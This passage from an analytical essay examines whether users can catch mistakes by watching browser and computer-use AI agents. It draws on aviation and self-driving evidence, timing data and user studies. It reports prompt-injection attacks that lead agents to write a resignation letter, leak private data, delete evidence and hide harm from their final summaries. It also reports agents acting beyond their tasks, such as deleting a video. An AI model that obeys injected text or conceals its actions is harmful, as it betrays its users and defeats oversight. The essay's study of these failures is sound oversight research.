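Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that users of an AI agent have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's steps and foreseeing the consequences, and that prolonged use of automation weakens the judgement this requires. They also warn that poor oversight may carry over into models trained on human feedback.

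This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Its argument that attention declines is better supported. Its proposals include interfaces that create friction at important moments, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating the people who supervise. A company could do all three, but someone using an agent at home has no one else to take a turn supervising.

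Another remedy is to make the agent fail more often on purpose, so that the user stays alert. Bainbridge thought this would be a mistake in a working system, because operators would stop trusting it.

### Airline crews who did not catch an error

Airline accidents provide evidence from outside the laboratory. The monitoring pilot, whose callouts Casner and Schooler counted, is also supposed to point out the flying pilot's mistakes. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or challenge a colleague's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%).

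Investigators named 53 of the 70 missed errors as a cause of the accident and another 12 as contributing to it. In 19 accidents, a monitoring failure followed the last error that investigators considered a cause. Catching that error was often the crew's final chance to prevent the crash.

Thirty-nine of the 70 were errors of omission, such as a captain's failure to abandon a bad landing approach. The NTSB pointed out that an omission may not draw attention and that there may be no distinct moment to object, so the monitoring pilot may wait in the hope that the captain will soon act. A browser agent can also make errors of omission, such as failing to ask for confirmation or leaving out an attachment, and nothing wrong appears on the screen when it does.

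The study measures failures to catch a person's errors, however, rather than an automated system's. The records did not show whether the monitoring pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet, and monitoring pilots had strong reasons to keep quiet. In more than 80% of the accidents, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that position, and a first officer may worry that an objection will look like a challenge to the captain's authority. The study also covers only flights that ended in accidents, so it can't show how many errors monitoring pilots caught on other flights.

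*What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, by Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, cites an International Civil Aviation Organization review of 24 accidents in which crews flew into the ground while in control of the aircraft. In half of them, the crew had not monitored properly.

The NTSB suggested that the flying pilot make deliberate mistakes in simulator training so that the other pilot could practise objecting. This avoids the problem Bainbridge saw in deliberate failures, because errors made in a simulator don't damage trust in the real aircraft.

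### The Tempe crash

Automation complacency contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit her. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car and take over if needed.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one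 second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

An NTSB engineer told the board that the operator had been watching a video and was suffering from "automation complacency", Transport Topics reported. She was only about 45 minutes into her shift, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation because the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Her experience is a better explanation, since the car had completed the same test route 72 times without incident, as Green notes in *Death By Uber 4*. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking away, but the car kept driving.

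The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency, and it traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

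Uber had also removed a safeguard that did not depend on the operator. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and Uber had switched both off during automated driving without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber made them available again.

### Blame on the person watching

Green agrees with the NTSB that 72 uneventful trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, so he finds it inexplicable that the agency named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He argues that terms such as "automation complacency" place the fault in the person's head. By regulation the NTSB does not assign blame, and its probable cause is meant as a finding of fact. But prosecutors charged the operator and found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

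The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human closest to an automated system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human takes the blame when the system fails, even when that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers.

The operator in Tempe does not fit the description perfectly. She was paid to watch the road and had been looking at her phone, which is very different from missing a faint signal after hours of trying to pay attention. Her failure doesn't excuse Uber, though, which had good reason to expect that some operators would stop paying attention and still built a car that depended on their attention.

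Lapses in monitoring are more excusable in users of browser agents than in plant operators, who are at least paid to monitor. Bainbridge described monitoring without the skill to take over as one of the worst kinds of job, because it is very boring, carries great responsibility and gives the worker no chance to acquire the qualities it requires. Willison, commenting on Atlas, called leaving security decisions to users an "unfair burden to place on almost any user". Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who lack the tools to do it well.

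Some of the responsibility belongs to users, who choose the task, know what they want and benefit from the result. In the post that Willison annotated, OpenAI's security chief recommended using Atlas's logged-in mode for well-defined tasks on very trusted sites. He wrote that adding ingredients to a shopping cart is safer than asking the agent to review one's emails and "take whatever actions are needed". Users can follow this advice before the agent starts, without needing to stay alert while it works.

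## Whether a watching user can recognise a wrong action and stop it in time

A user who chooses a narrow task, stays at the screen and pays attention can still fail to prevent a harmful action. The action may not look wrong, or the agent may complete it before the user can respond.

### What a user can see of an injection

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet servers for text that gives instructions to AI systems, and confirmed about 15,400 cases. About 70% were in parts of a page's data that a browser never displays. Another 4,608 were in the page's ordinary content. When the researchers reloaded those pages in January 2026, about a third of these cases had disappeared, and a person could have seen only 236 of the rest, about 8%.

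Many of these instructions were not attacks on users. Some site owners had written them to protect their content or detect bots. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have missed unusual wording. The figures are good evidence that people who write such text rarely mean it for human readers, but weaker evidence about the attacks a particular user will meet.

An agent that works only from screenshots, as Operator did, can't read text that the browser doesn't display, so an attacker who wants to influence it has to put instructions on the screen, where a person could in principle read them too. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, built 306 test cases of this kind on copies of shopping, travel, news, email and messaging sites, and wrote that such attacks are "typically easy for humans to detect". They did not test this on people, and their scenario assumes that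 the user has handed over the task and isn't supervising it.

In the attack on Atlas that ended in a resignation letter, a watching user might have seen the agent open the planted email, but an agent can close a message before a person has time to read it. The letter itself is much easier to recognise, because anyone who reads its first line knows that something has gone wrong. The user then has until the agent clicks "Send" to stop it.

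Someone who watches the agent has an advantage over someone who reads only its closing message, because a reassuring message is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to make agents do something harmful without leaving a clue in the final response. They succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts, and all 13 models failed at least sometimes.

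### Whether the action looks wrong

Some wrong actions are easy to recognise. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is supposed to summarise unread emails but forwards the user's tax documents to an attacker. Writing a summary doesn't involve sending anything, so the user only has to notice that the agent is composing a message.

Other errors are plausible, because the agent does the right kind of thing and gets a detail wrong. All five of the serious mistakes that OpenAI found when testing Operator seem to be of this kind. OpenAI published only a list of them, so the other columns below describe how such tasks usually look:

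| Mistake | What shows on the screen | What the user has to notice | Whether the user can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the wrong recipient | A name in the address line | That it is the wrong person, perhaps one with a similar name | No, once the email has arrived |
| Labels removed in bulk (two cases) | A block of selected emails and a click in a menu | That some of those emails should keep the label | Only with a record of which emails had it |
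| Medication reminder on the wrong date | A date in a form | That the date is wrong | Yes, if the user notices before the reminder matters |
| Wrong item in a food order | The item in the basket and again at the checkout | That it is not the dish they asked for | Only until the restaurant starts on the order |

The user has the best chance of catching a mistake in time with the food order, because the item stays visible for several steps and the user knows what they wanted to eat. Mistakes with the labels are the hardest to catch, because checking several hundred selected emails takes much longer than clicking "Remove".

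People can judge an agent's actions very consistently under good conditions. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that three annotators independently labelled 2,264 steps from recorded runs of computer-use agents. Their agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They could see the request, the whole history, and the screen before and after each action. The agent did not move on while they were deciding, because the runs were recordings.

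A user in watch mode has to decide before seeing the result. Wrong actions are also much rarer in real use than in this set, where they made up 44% of the steps. The instructions told annotators to accept an action if it could plausibly support the user's task, so a wrong date might well have counted as correct. The high agreement is therefore mainly evidence about obvious errors.

In one of the researchers' constructed examples, an intermediate case, a user asks an agent to extract the subtitles from a video and save them as a file. The agent does so, then deletes the video, as if tidying up. The request gave it no reason to delete anything, but a watcher would see only one short command, entered after the job seemed to be finished.

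Some harmful actions leave no visible trace, so enlarging the view or trying harder to spot them doesn't help. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can change a hidden settings file while the screen stays the same. An agent that tidies a folder may also finish the job but silently overwrite files that the user wanted to keep. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack on Atlas, the form submitted itself, so a user waiting for the agent to click "Submit" would have been too late to stop it.

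### Errors that begin before they show

The step that causes a failure often comes before anything looks wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in coding agents by restarting failed runs many times from intermediate points and measuring how often the agent went on to succeed. The decisive step is the one where this success rate falls most. The point of no return is the step after which the agent almost never recovers.

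In most of the failed runs, the agent was only reading something at the decisive step. The point of no return came a median of six steps later. A person with a background in software engineering read the records of 30 failed runs without knowing how they had ended and tried to mark the first mistake in each. They marked the decisive step in two runs, marked a step after the point of no return in ten, and found no mistake in seven.

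These numbers come from one reader and one kind of work, so they won't carry over directly to browsers, but the pattern probably will. If the user knows two Annas and the agent looks up the wrong one, that step looks like any other search, and the mistake becomes visible only when the wrong Anna's address appears in the email. But a browser user has one advantage over the coding agent, because the user can still correct the address until the agent sends the email.

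### How fast agents act

In 2025, agents were slow enough to follow easily. They took longer than people to finish the same tasks. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that two leading agents spent more than half of their time on planning, and sometimes close to 75%.

Current agents are faster, and they do more between pauses. They can issue several actions as a batch, such as clicking on a field, typing some text and pressing Enter, without pausing to look at the result in between. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed current agents on 50 desktop tasks in *cua-speedrun*. At their low reasoning settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 89.5 seconds and 19 actions per task, in about six batches, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 86 seconds and 24 actions, in 14 batches.

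The average of about four seconds per action is misleading because the actions come in bursts. In GPT-6 Astra's runs, the computer needed only 12.7 seconds per task to carry out the actions and return screenshots. On average, the user waits about 13 seconds for the model, then three actions happen in about two seconds. Much of those two seconds was a built-in delay to let the application respond. When the researchers removed such delays, a click took 28 milliseconds and typing 100 characters took 15 milliseconds.

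A user watching such an agent sees a still screen for most of the task and needs to be looking during the short burst of actions, which comes without warning. These timings come from a test system, and a consumer product may run more slowly or ask for confirmation before the last action. But speed is a selling point, so developers have little reason to keep agents slow for the people watching them.

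### The chance that a glance is enough

Suppose a harmful sequence lasts 9 seconds from the first visible sign to the irreversible click, and the user glances at the agent every 20 seconds. The user sees the sequence before the click only if it begins in the last 9 seconds before a glance. If it is equally likely to begin at any point between two glances, the chance of that is 9 ÷ 20, or 45%. If the glances come at random times and average one every 20 seconds, the chance falls to about 36%.

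A glance that comes just before the click is no use, because the user still has to recognise the problem and press a button. If that takes 3 seconds, the glance has to fall in the first 6 seconds of the sequence, and the chance drops to 30%. With regular glances every 20 seconds, the results for sequences of different lengths are:

| Length of the visible harmful sequence | Chance that a glance falls inside it | Chance that the glance leaves 3 seconds to respond |
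|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 10% | 0% |
| 9 seconds | 45% | 30% |
| 15 seconds | 75% | 60% |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 100% |

The 2-second sequence in the top row is about as long as one of GPT-6 Astra's bursts. A user who needs 3 seconds to respond can't stop it in time, even if they watch the screen constantly. In the 30-second row, glancing works as well as constant watching, provided the user recognises the problem when they look.

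Errors that develop slowly give a user more chances to notice them. If a wrong turn came six batches before the irreversible action, as it might by loose analogy with the coding agents, the user would have about 37 seconds with Claude Opus 5 and about 90 with GPT-6 Astra. The user would probably glance at the screen several times in that period, but the early glances would show the agent doing ordinary things. Some injections take longer. OpenAI's automated attacker could lead the Atlas agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps, and a user who looked up during one would have a good chance of finding the agent somewhere it had no reason to be.

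### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured reaction times much more thoroughly for drivers than for people watching browser agents. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long people take to resume control of an automated car, measured from a warning or critical event to the first braking, steering or button press. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean for partial automation was 2.14 seconds.

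Several of the results are relevant to browser users. Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers also responded about one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment than on their first, which suggests that people who almost never have to stop their agent will be slow when they do. They responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration warning than to a purely visual one, although that comparison rests on five or fewer studies.

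The 3 seconds assumed for the browser user may be too short. In 486 of the 520 conditions, the car prompted the driver to take over, but a user in watch mode gets no prompt when the agent makes a mistake. An obstacle in the road is also easier to recognise than a wrong name in an address line, which the user has to read and compare with what they intended. The driving averages are also too low because they leave out drivers who never reacted.

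Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when the time available was large than when it was small, presumably because they used it to check their mirrors and adjust their position. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, notes that these slower take-overs were generally better. Under time pressure, some drivers reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues also discuss two earlier reviews of how much time is enough. One concluded that anything under 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other that 10 seconds seemed adequate.

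### Pausing without danger

A browser agent can usually pause without harm, so its user can stop it first and decide afterwards, while a driver who takes over has to do the right thing at once. The page stays as it is while the user reads the address line, looks up the right contact or scrolls back to the request. After the few seconds it takes to press the button, the user can spend ten minutes deciding. This is the strongest argument that watching could work better in a browser than in a car.

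A false alarm also does little harm when the user can pause the agent. Braking hard for an imaginary obstacle can cause a crash, while pausing an agent for no reason usually wastes a few seconds. Exceptions, such as a ticket site that holds seats for only a few minutes, are rare, and the loss is usually small.

However, the pause has to take effect quickly enough. If the software checks for a pause only between batches of actions, pressing the button during a batch does not stop the rest of that batch. Checking before every action would give the user a better chance of stopping a wrong one.

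Pausing an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Bang and colleagues note that nobody can simply reset a live website to an earlier state, and going back a page doesn't recall an email. They found that current computer-use agents rarely return to an earlier state on their own. Explicit recovery made success more than ten times as likely, but asking the agent to repair the damage is still risky, because a poor attempt could throw the task further off course.

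Because pausing is safe, designers can also give users more time. One way is to make the agent issue one action at a time. When Aggarwal and colleagues imposed this on GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127. Delaying only the actions that are hard to reverse would add less time. If the agent displayed a finished email for ten seconds before sending it, the 2-second sequence in the table would last 12 seconds, and the chance of a useful glance would rise from zero to 45%. A task with three such emails would take half a minute longer. The delay would help most with an error like the resignation letter, which a user recognises on sight, and least with a wrong date that still looks reasonable after ten seconds.

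## Studies of people supervising computer agents

Timings and glance rates are only indirect evidence of how much a supervising user would catch. Since 2025, researchers have also given people computer agents that go wrong and recorded what the people noticed. A direct test of watch mode would have people spend days or weeks supervising a live agent that almost never fails, and would count the failures they stop. No published study appears to do this, but several test parts of it.

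### Overseeing Operator on deceptive websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to watch mode in form, because its set-up was modelled on Operator's. The researchers built 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video. Each contained one dark pattern, a page design that manipulates visitors into choices against their own interests, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to sharing data. In sessions of about an hour over Zoom, 22 people did eight tasks themselves and oversaw Operator on eight others. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

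Participants oversaw Operator by watching a recording of it doing the task, which they could pause. Letting the video play counted as approving Operator's actions, and skipping the task counted as disagreeing with them.

Participants avoided the dark patterns more often when they oversaw Operator, and the average avoidance rate across the 16 tasks rose from 72% to 85%. The paper reports that oversight improved the rate on 14 of the 16 tasks, but this includes four ties at 100%. The rate rose on ten tasks and fell on two.

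Much of this improvement may come from Operator itself. When the researchers ran it without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, someone who let the video play without looking would have avoided those 11 as well. The overseer's own contribution would then show mainly in the other five:

| Dark pattern | What the page does | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while overseeing |
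|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | Selects settings in advance that the visitor may not want | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | Uses confusing wording, such as double negatives | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | Presses the visitor to share personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Forced registration | Makes an optional account look compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Hidden information | Disguises something relevant or makes it look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

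The average for these five rose from 33% to 54%, so overseers still fell for nearly half. Only about 11 people did each task each way, so one person changes a rate by about nine points. Participants almost always looked closely when Operator prompted them to confirm something, so part of the gain may come from these prompts rather than from watching.

When Operator didn't ask, most participants accepted what it did until something surprised them, such as it skipping the terms and conditions. They then often gave up on the task, avoiding the dark pattern without recognising it. Participants lost nothing by giving up, but someone ordering groceries at home would not receive them.

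Participants also noticed dark patterns slightly less often when they were overseeing. They reported seeing none after 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. The researchers attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people follow the agent's path and ignore the rest of the page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between Operator's written plan and its browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice.

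Because participants watched recordings, the study gives only limited evidence about live supervision. They could not take over the browser and had no money or data at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be with their own accounts. But every website had a dark pattern, and the researchers asked after each task whether participants had noticed one, which probably made them more careful from the second task on. The tasks were also short, and the paper does not report whether people noticed less as the session went on.

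People have trouble with the same kinds of page when nobody has primed them. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 real commercial websites. Most of their 29 human participants did not realise that the researchers had added anything. Working without an agent, participants avoided more overt designs, such as guilt-inducing messages and fake reviews, more than 85% of the time, but avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. The five agents in the study were also weakest on those three.

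This overlap matters because a supervisor helps most where their blind spots differ from the agent's. If an agent falls for half of the traps and the user misses half of those, a quarter get through. But if the user misses every trap that fools the agent, half get through and watching adds nothing. The 80% for bad defaults in the earlier study suggests that the overlap is only partial, at least when the agent draws attention to the choice.

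### Noticing problems while the agent works

In the largest experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online to work with live agents that the researchers had compromised. They gave each person three of nine tasks, which took 20 to 25 minutes in total. In one task, participants picked the best job candidate, and a hidden note in a CV skewed the agent's ranking. In another, they reviewed and answered emails, and a malicious message made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence.

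After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. By this measure, 8.6% of people who saw only a general warning at the start noticed something, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder with every response from the agent and 25% of those who were interrupted by a dialogue box at suspicious output. Fewer could say what had gone wrong (2.7% with the general warning and 17.2% with the dialogue box). The paper gives conflicting group sizes, about 100 people for each kind of warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall rate.

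The dialogue box raised the rate from 6% to 40% for cover letters, but only from 9% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since a user can check a letter's format at a glance but has to work to check whether an email is authentic. Most people supervising a browser agent in their mailbox would face the harder check.

Every task contained an attack, but this high frequency probably did little to raise the 8.6% rate. Frequent attacks make people more alert only if they notice them, and to most participants nothing seemed to have happened. A more serious limit of the experiment is that some attacks left very little to see, so the low rate reflects both people who overlooked visible signs and people who had no visible signs to notice.

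Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied ordinary agent mistakes, not ones caused by attacks. Their *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once on Magentic-UI, an agent whose interface shows a live view of its browser beside a written log of its steps. They could watch, take over, approve actions or ignore the agent until it finished.

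Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended in a wrong result. These were one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and ten of 12 to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. The price also depends on whether the family lives in Washington State, and the agent assumed that it did not. Only two participants noticed this assumption. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other was looking at the task at the right moment.

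Some participants noticed a problem but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. This participant needed stronger evidence before acting, so a clearer view of the page would not have helped. Another participant added two side dishes to the pizza order and believed the log entry showing three items in the cart, although the browser had added only two.

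This study comes closest to everyday supervision because the agent was live and made its own errors, and participants had other work to do. But the agent made errors often, the session lasted only an hour, and most participants were gathering information, so they could correct mistakes afterwards.

### Checking finished work

Eight of those 12 participants said they would like to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore used their other two studies to test how well people check a finished run.

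In the second study, participants judged an agent's answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when it was a short text with links to the evidence, and 65% when it was a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Watching an agent may therefore fail to reveal its errors, because the watcher sees mostly its process.

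In the third study, the researchers compared the old display with a new one that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and could use the web to check. Overall accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so this small gain came entirely from judging more of the right answers correctly. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

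With the old display, participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) and two of 24 right ones (8%), which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 and a response criterion (c) of about 0.6. They could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but leaned towards accepting answers. Half of the answers were wrong, so the most accurate strategy was to lean neither way, although participants did not know the proportion. They also had about four minutes for each answer, much longer than a user in watch mode has before the agent's next click.

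Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined whether people notice their own lapses. They had 36 people write six short Python programs with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two programs, had an obvious fault that made the automatic tests fail in two, and had a silent fault the tests did not catch in two. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

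Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results halfway through the session barely changed their confidence, but they fixed 51% of the silent faults in the second half, up from 28% in the first. Practice may account for some of this improvement.

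Most of the participants who failed had tried to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required tests, but in only 40 did they check for a risk specific to the task. They produced evidence that could reveal the fault in 35 cases, recognised what it meant in 30 and fixed the fault in 26. They fixed two more faults in other ways. The largest drop, from 65 cases to 40, came when they had to decide what to check. In one task, for example, the program had to keep a running total of charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

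Reading an agent's code is different from watching it click, but the study is also relevant to presence checks. When participants fixed a silent fault, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. Resolved faults also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for missed ones. An inactivity timer would have been more likely to pause the agent for the people who were checking most carefully. Neither eye-tracking smart glasses nor a watch that recorded heartbeat and breathing reliably showed who was about to miss a fault.

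In the same study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. This would fit the idea that a failure makes people alert and a single success is enough to relax them again.

The evidence for this is weak, however, because the 11 cases came from only six people. Participants also resolved about 39% of the silent faults that came before any obvious one, so if their alertness had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39% instead of dropping to 9%. Chance or differences between the tasks probably explain part of the gap, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

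### How closely people watch in practice

In these experiments, people knew that the researchers were recording them and had set aside time for the task. Interviews suggest that users watch much less when nobody asks them to. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 16 of whom used coding agents several times a week. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who did "eyeballed" it. Developers noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

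This way of working was partly sensible. The developers gave the agent written instructions and limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with it and split the work into small pieces that they could check once the agent had finished. One read and approved every line of code. Intervening halfway also seldom helped, because an agent that had gone off course often stayed off course, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

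Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and both the agents and the habits are more than a year old. But the participants were experienced professionals who could follow what the agent was doing, and they still preferred to check its work at the end. Developers can do this because they can usually test code before anyone uses it, but checking an email after the agent has sent it is too late to prevent a mistake.

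Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who gave similar accounts. One watched YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another stopped checking once the agent seemed to be doing well. Some said they had chosen not to look. Others realised only later that they had been careless, including one who became alert again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

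Usage data cover far more people, though in less detail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports how people supervise Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. This rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

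Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve actions one by one and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring.

The data can also be read less favourably. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. After switching to automatic approval, the same user has to interrupt the agent, so interruptions could rise even if the user caught fewer errors overall. The comparison is also between people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more skilled or more trusting from the start. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so the supervision they give up may not have been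 very close.

Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason, and in 32% users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and smaller groups wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many turns needed a correction, so we can't use this figure to calculate how often users catch errors.

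People also supervise complex work less closely than simple work. When developers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, the agent makes up for some of this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Less supervision can also go with better results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The data come from only one company's programming tool, and Anthropic can see when users step in but not which errors they overlook.

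### What a direct test of watch mode would take

Each of these studies lacks something that watch mode depends on:

| Study | What people supervised | How often it went wrong | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Recordings of Operator | A dark pattern in every task | About an hour |
| Li and colleagues | Live agents under attack | An attack in every task | 20–25 minutes |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | A live agent, three tasks at once | 16 of 31 attempts | An hour |
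| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Finished runs | Half of the answers | An hour |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code from a live agent | Four of six tasks | One session |
| Anthropic's usage data | Live agents in real work | Unknown | Months |

None of the experiments exposed participants to rare failures or measured whether detection declined over a long watch. Li and colleagues suggest studying the decline of vigilance in future research. The usage data cover months of real work but don't record the agent's errors.

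Other recent studies are related to the question but don't answer it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 people respond to a scripted day of 18 agent actions. The experiment compared ways of approving actions and did not study watching. Participants took about 11 minutes on average. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had students complete five tasks with a live agent in 25 to 30 minutes and then surveyed them about trust and control. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked people how they had responded, or would respond, to five kinds of agent failure.

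The main obstacle to a direct test is that rare failures take a long time to collect. To estimate a detection rate to within ten percentage points either way with 95% confidence, a researcher needs to observe about 96 failures:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

If half of the tasks go wrong, 192 tasks are enough, and at five minutes each they take 16 hours of supervision. If one task in 100 goes wrong, the study needs 9,600 tasks and 800 hours. If one in 1,000 goes wrong, it needs 8,000 hours.

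Comparing two designs takes longer still. If watch mode raised detection from 50% to 65%, researchers would need roughly 170 failures with watch mode and 170 without it to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. At one failure in 100 tasks, that is 34,000 tasks and about 2,800 hours. The real numbers would be higher because failures faced by the same person are not fully independent.

Companies that run agents could collect this much data more easily than a university laboratory could. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so 40 users would produce 800 hours of use in a week, though they don't spend all of that time supervising.

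Mitchell and colleagues suggest recording how long people take to review an agent's work, which could give evidence of fading attention even without any failures. Attention is probably fading if reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or if reviews don't get longer as the work becomes more complex. A developer could track review times over months of ordinary use, but they would not show how many errors people miss.

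A developer could measure that by planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe canaries, known items inserted into a system to reveal hidden failures. For a browser agent, a canary might be a draft email with the wrong recipient, which the software would never send, whatever the user did. Inserting one in every 100 tasks would give the developer a known number of failures at a realistic rate, and the developer could compare the share that users caught in the first week with the share they caught in the tenth.

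As Bainbridge warned, users who discover the planted errors may trust the agent less. Users would also have to agree to the test in advance, and knowing that some errors are deliberate will probably make them look harder than usual. The detection rate from such a study would therefore be more of an upper limit than an estimate of how often users catch errors at home.

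## Confirmations, alerts and automated reviewers as alternatives to watching

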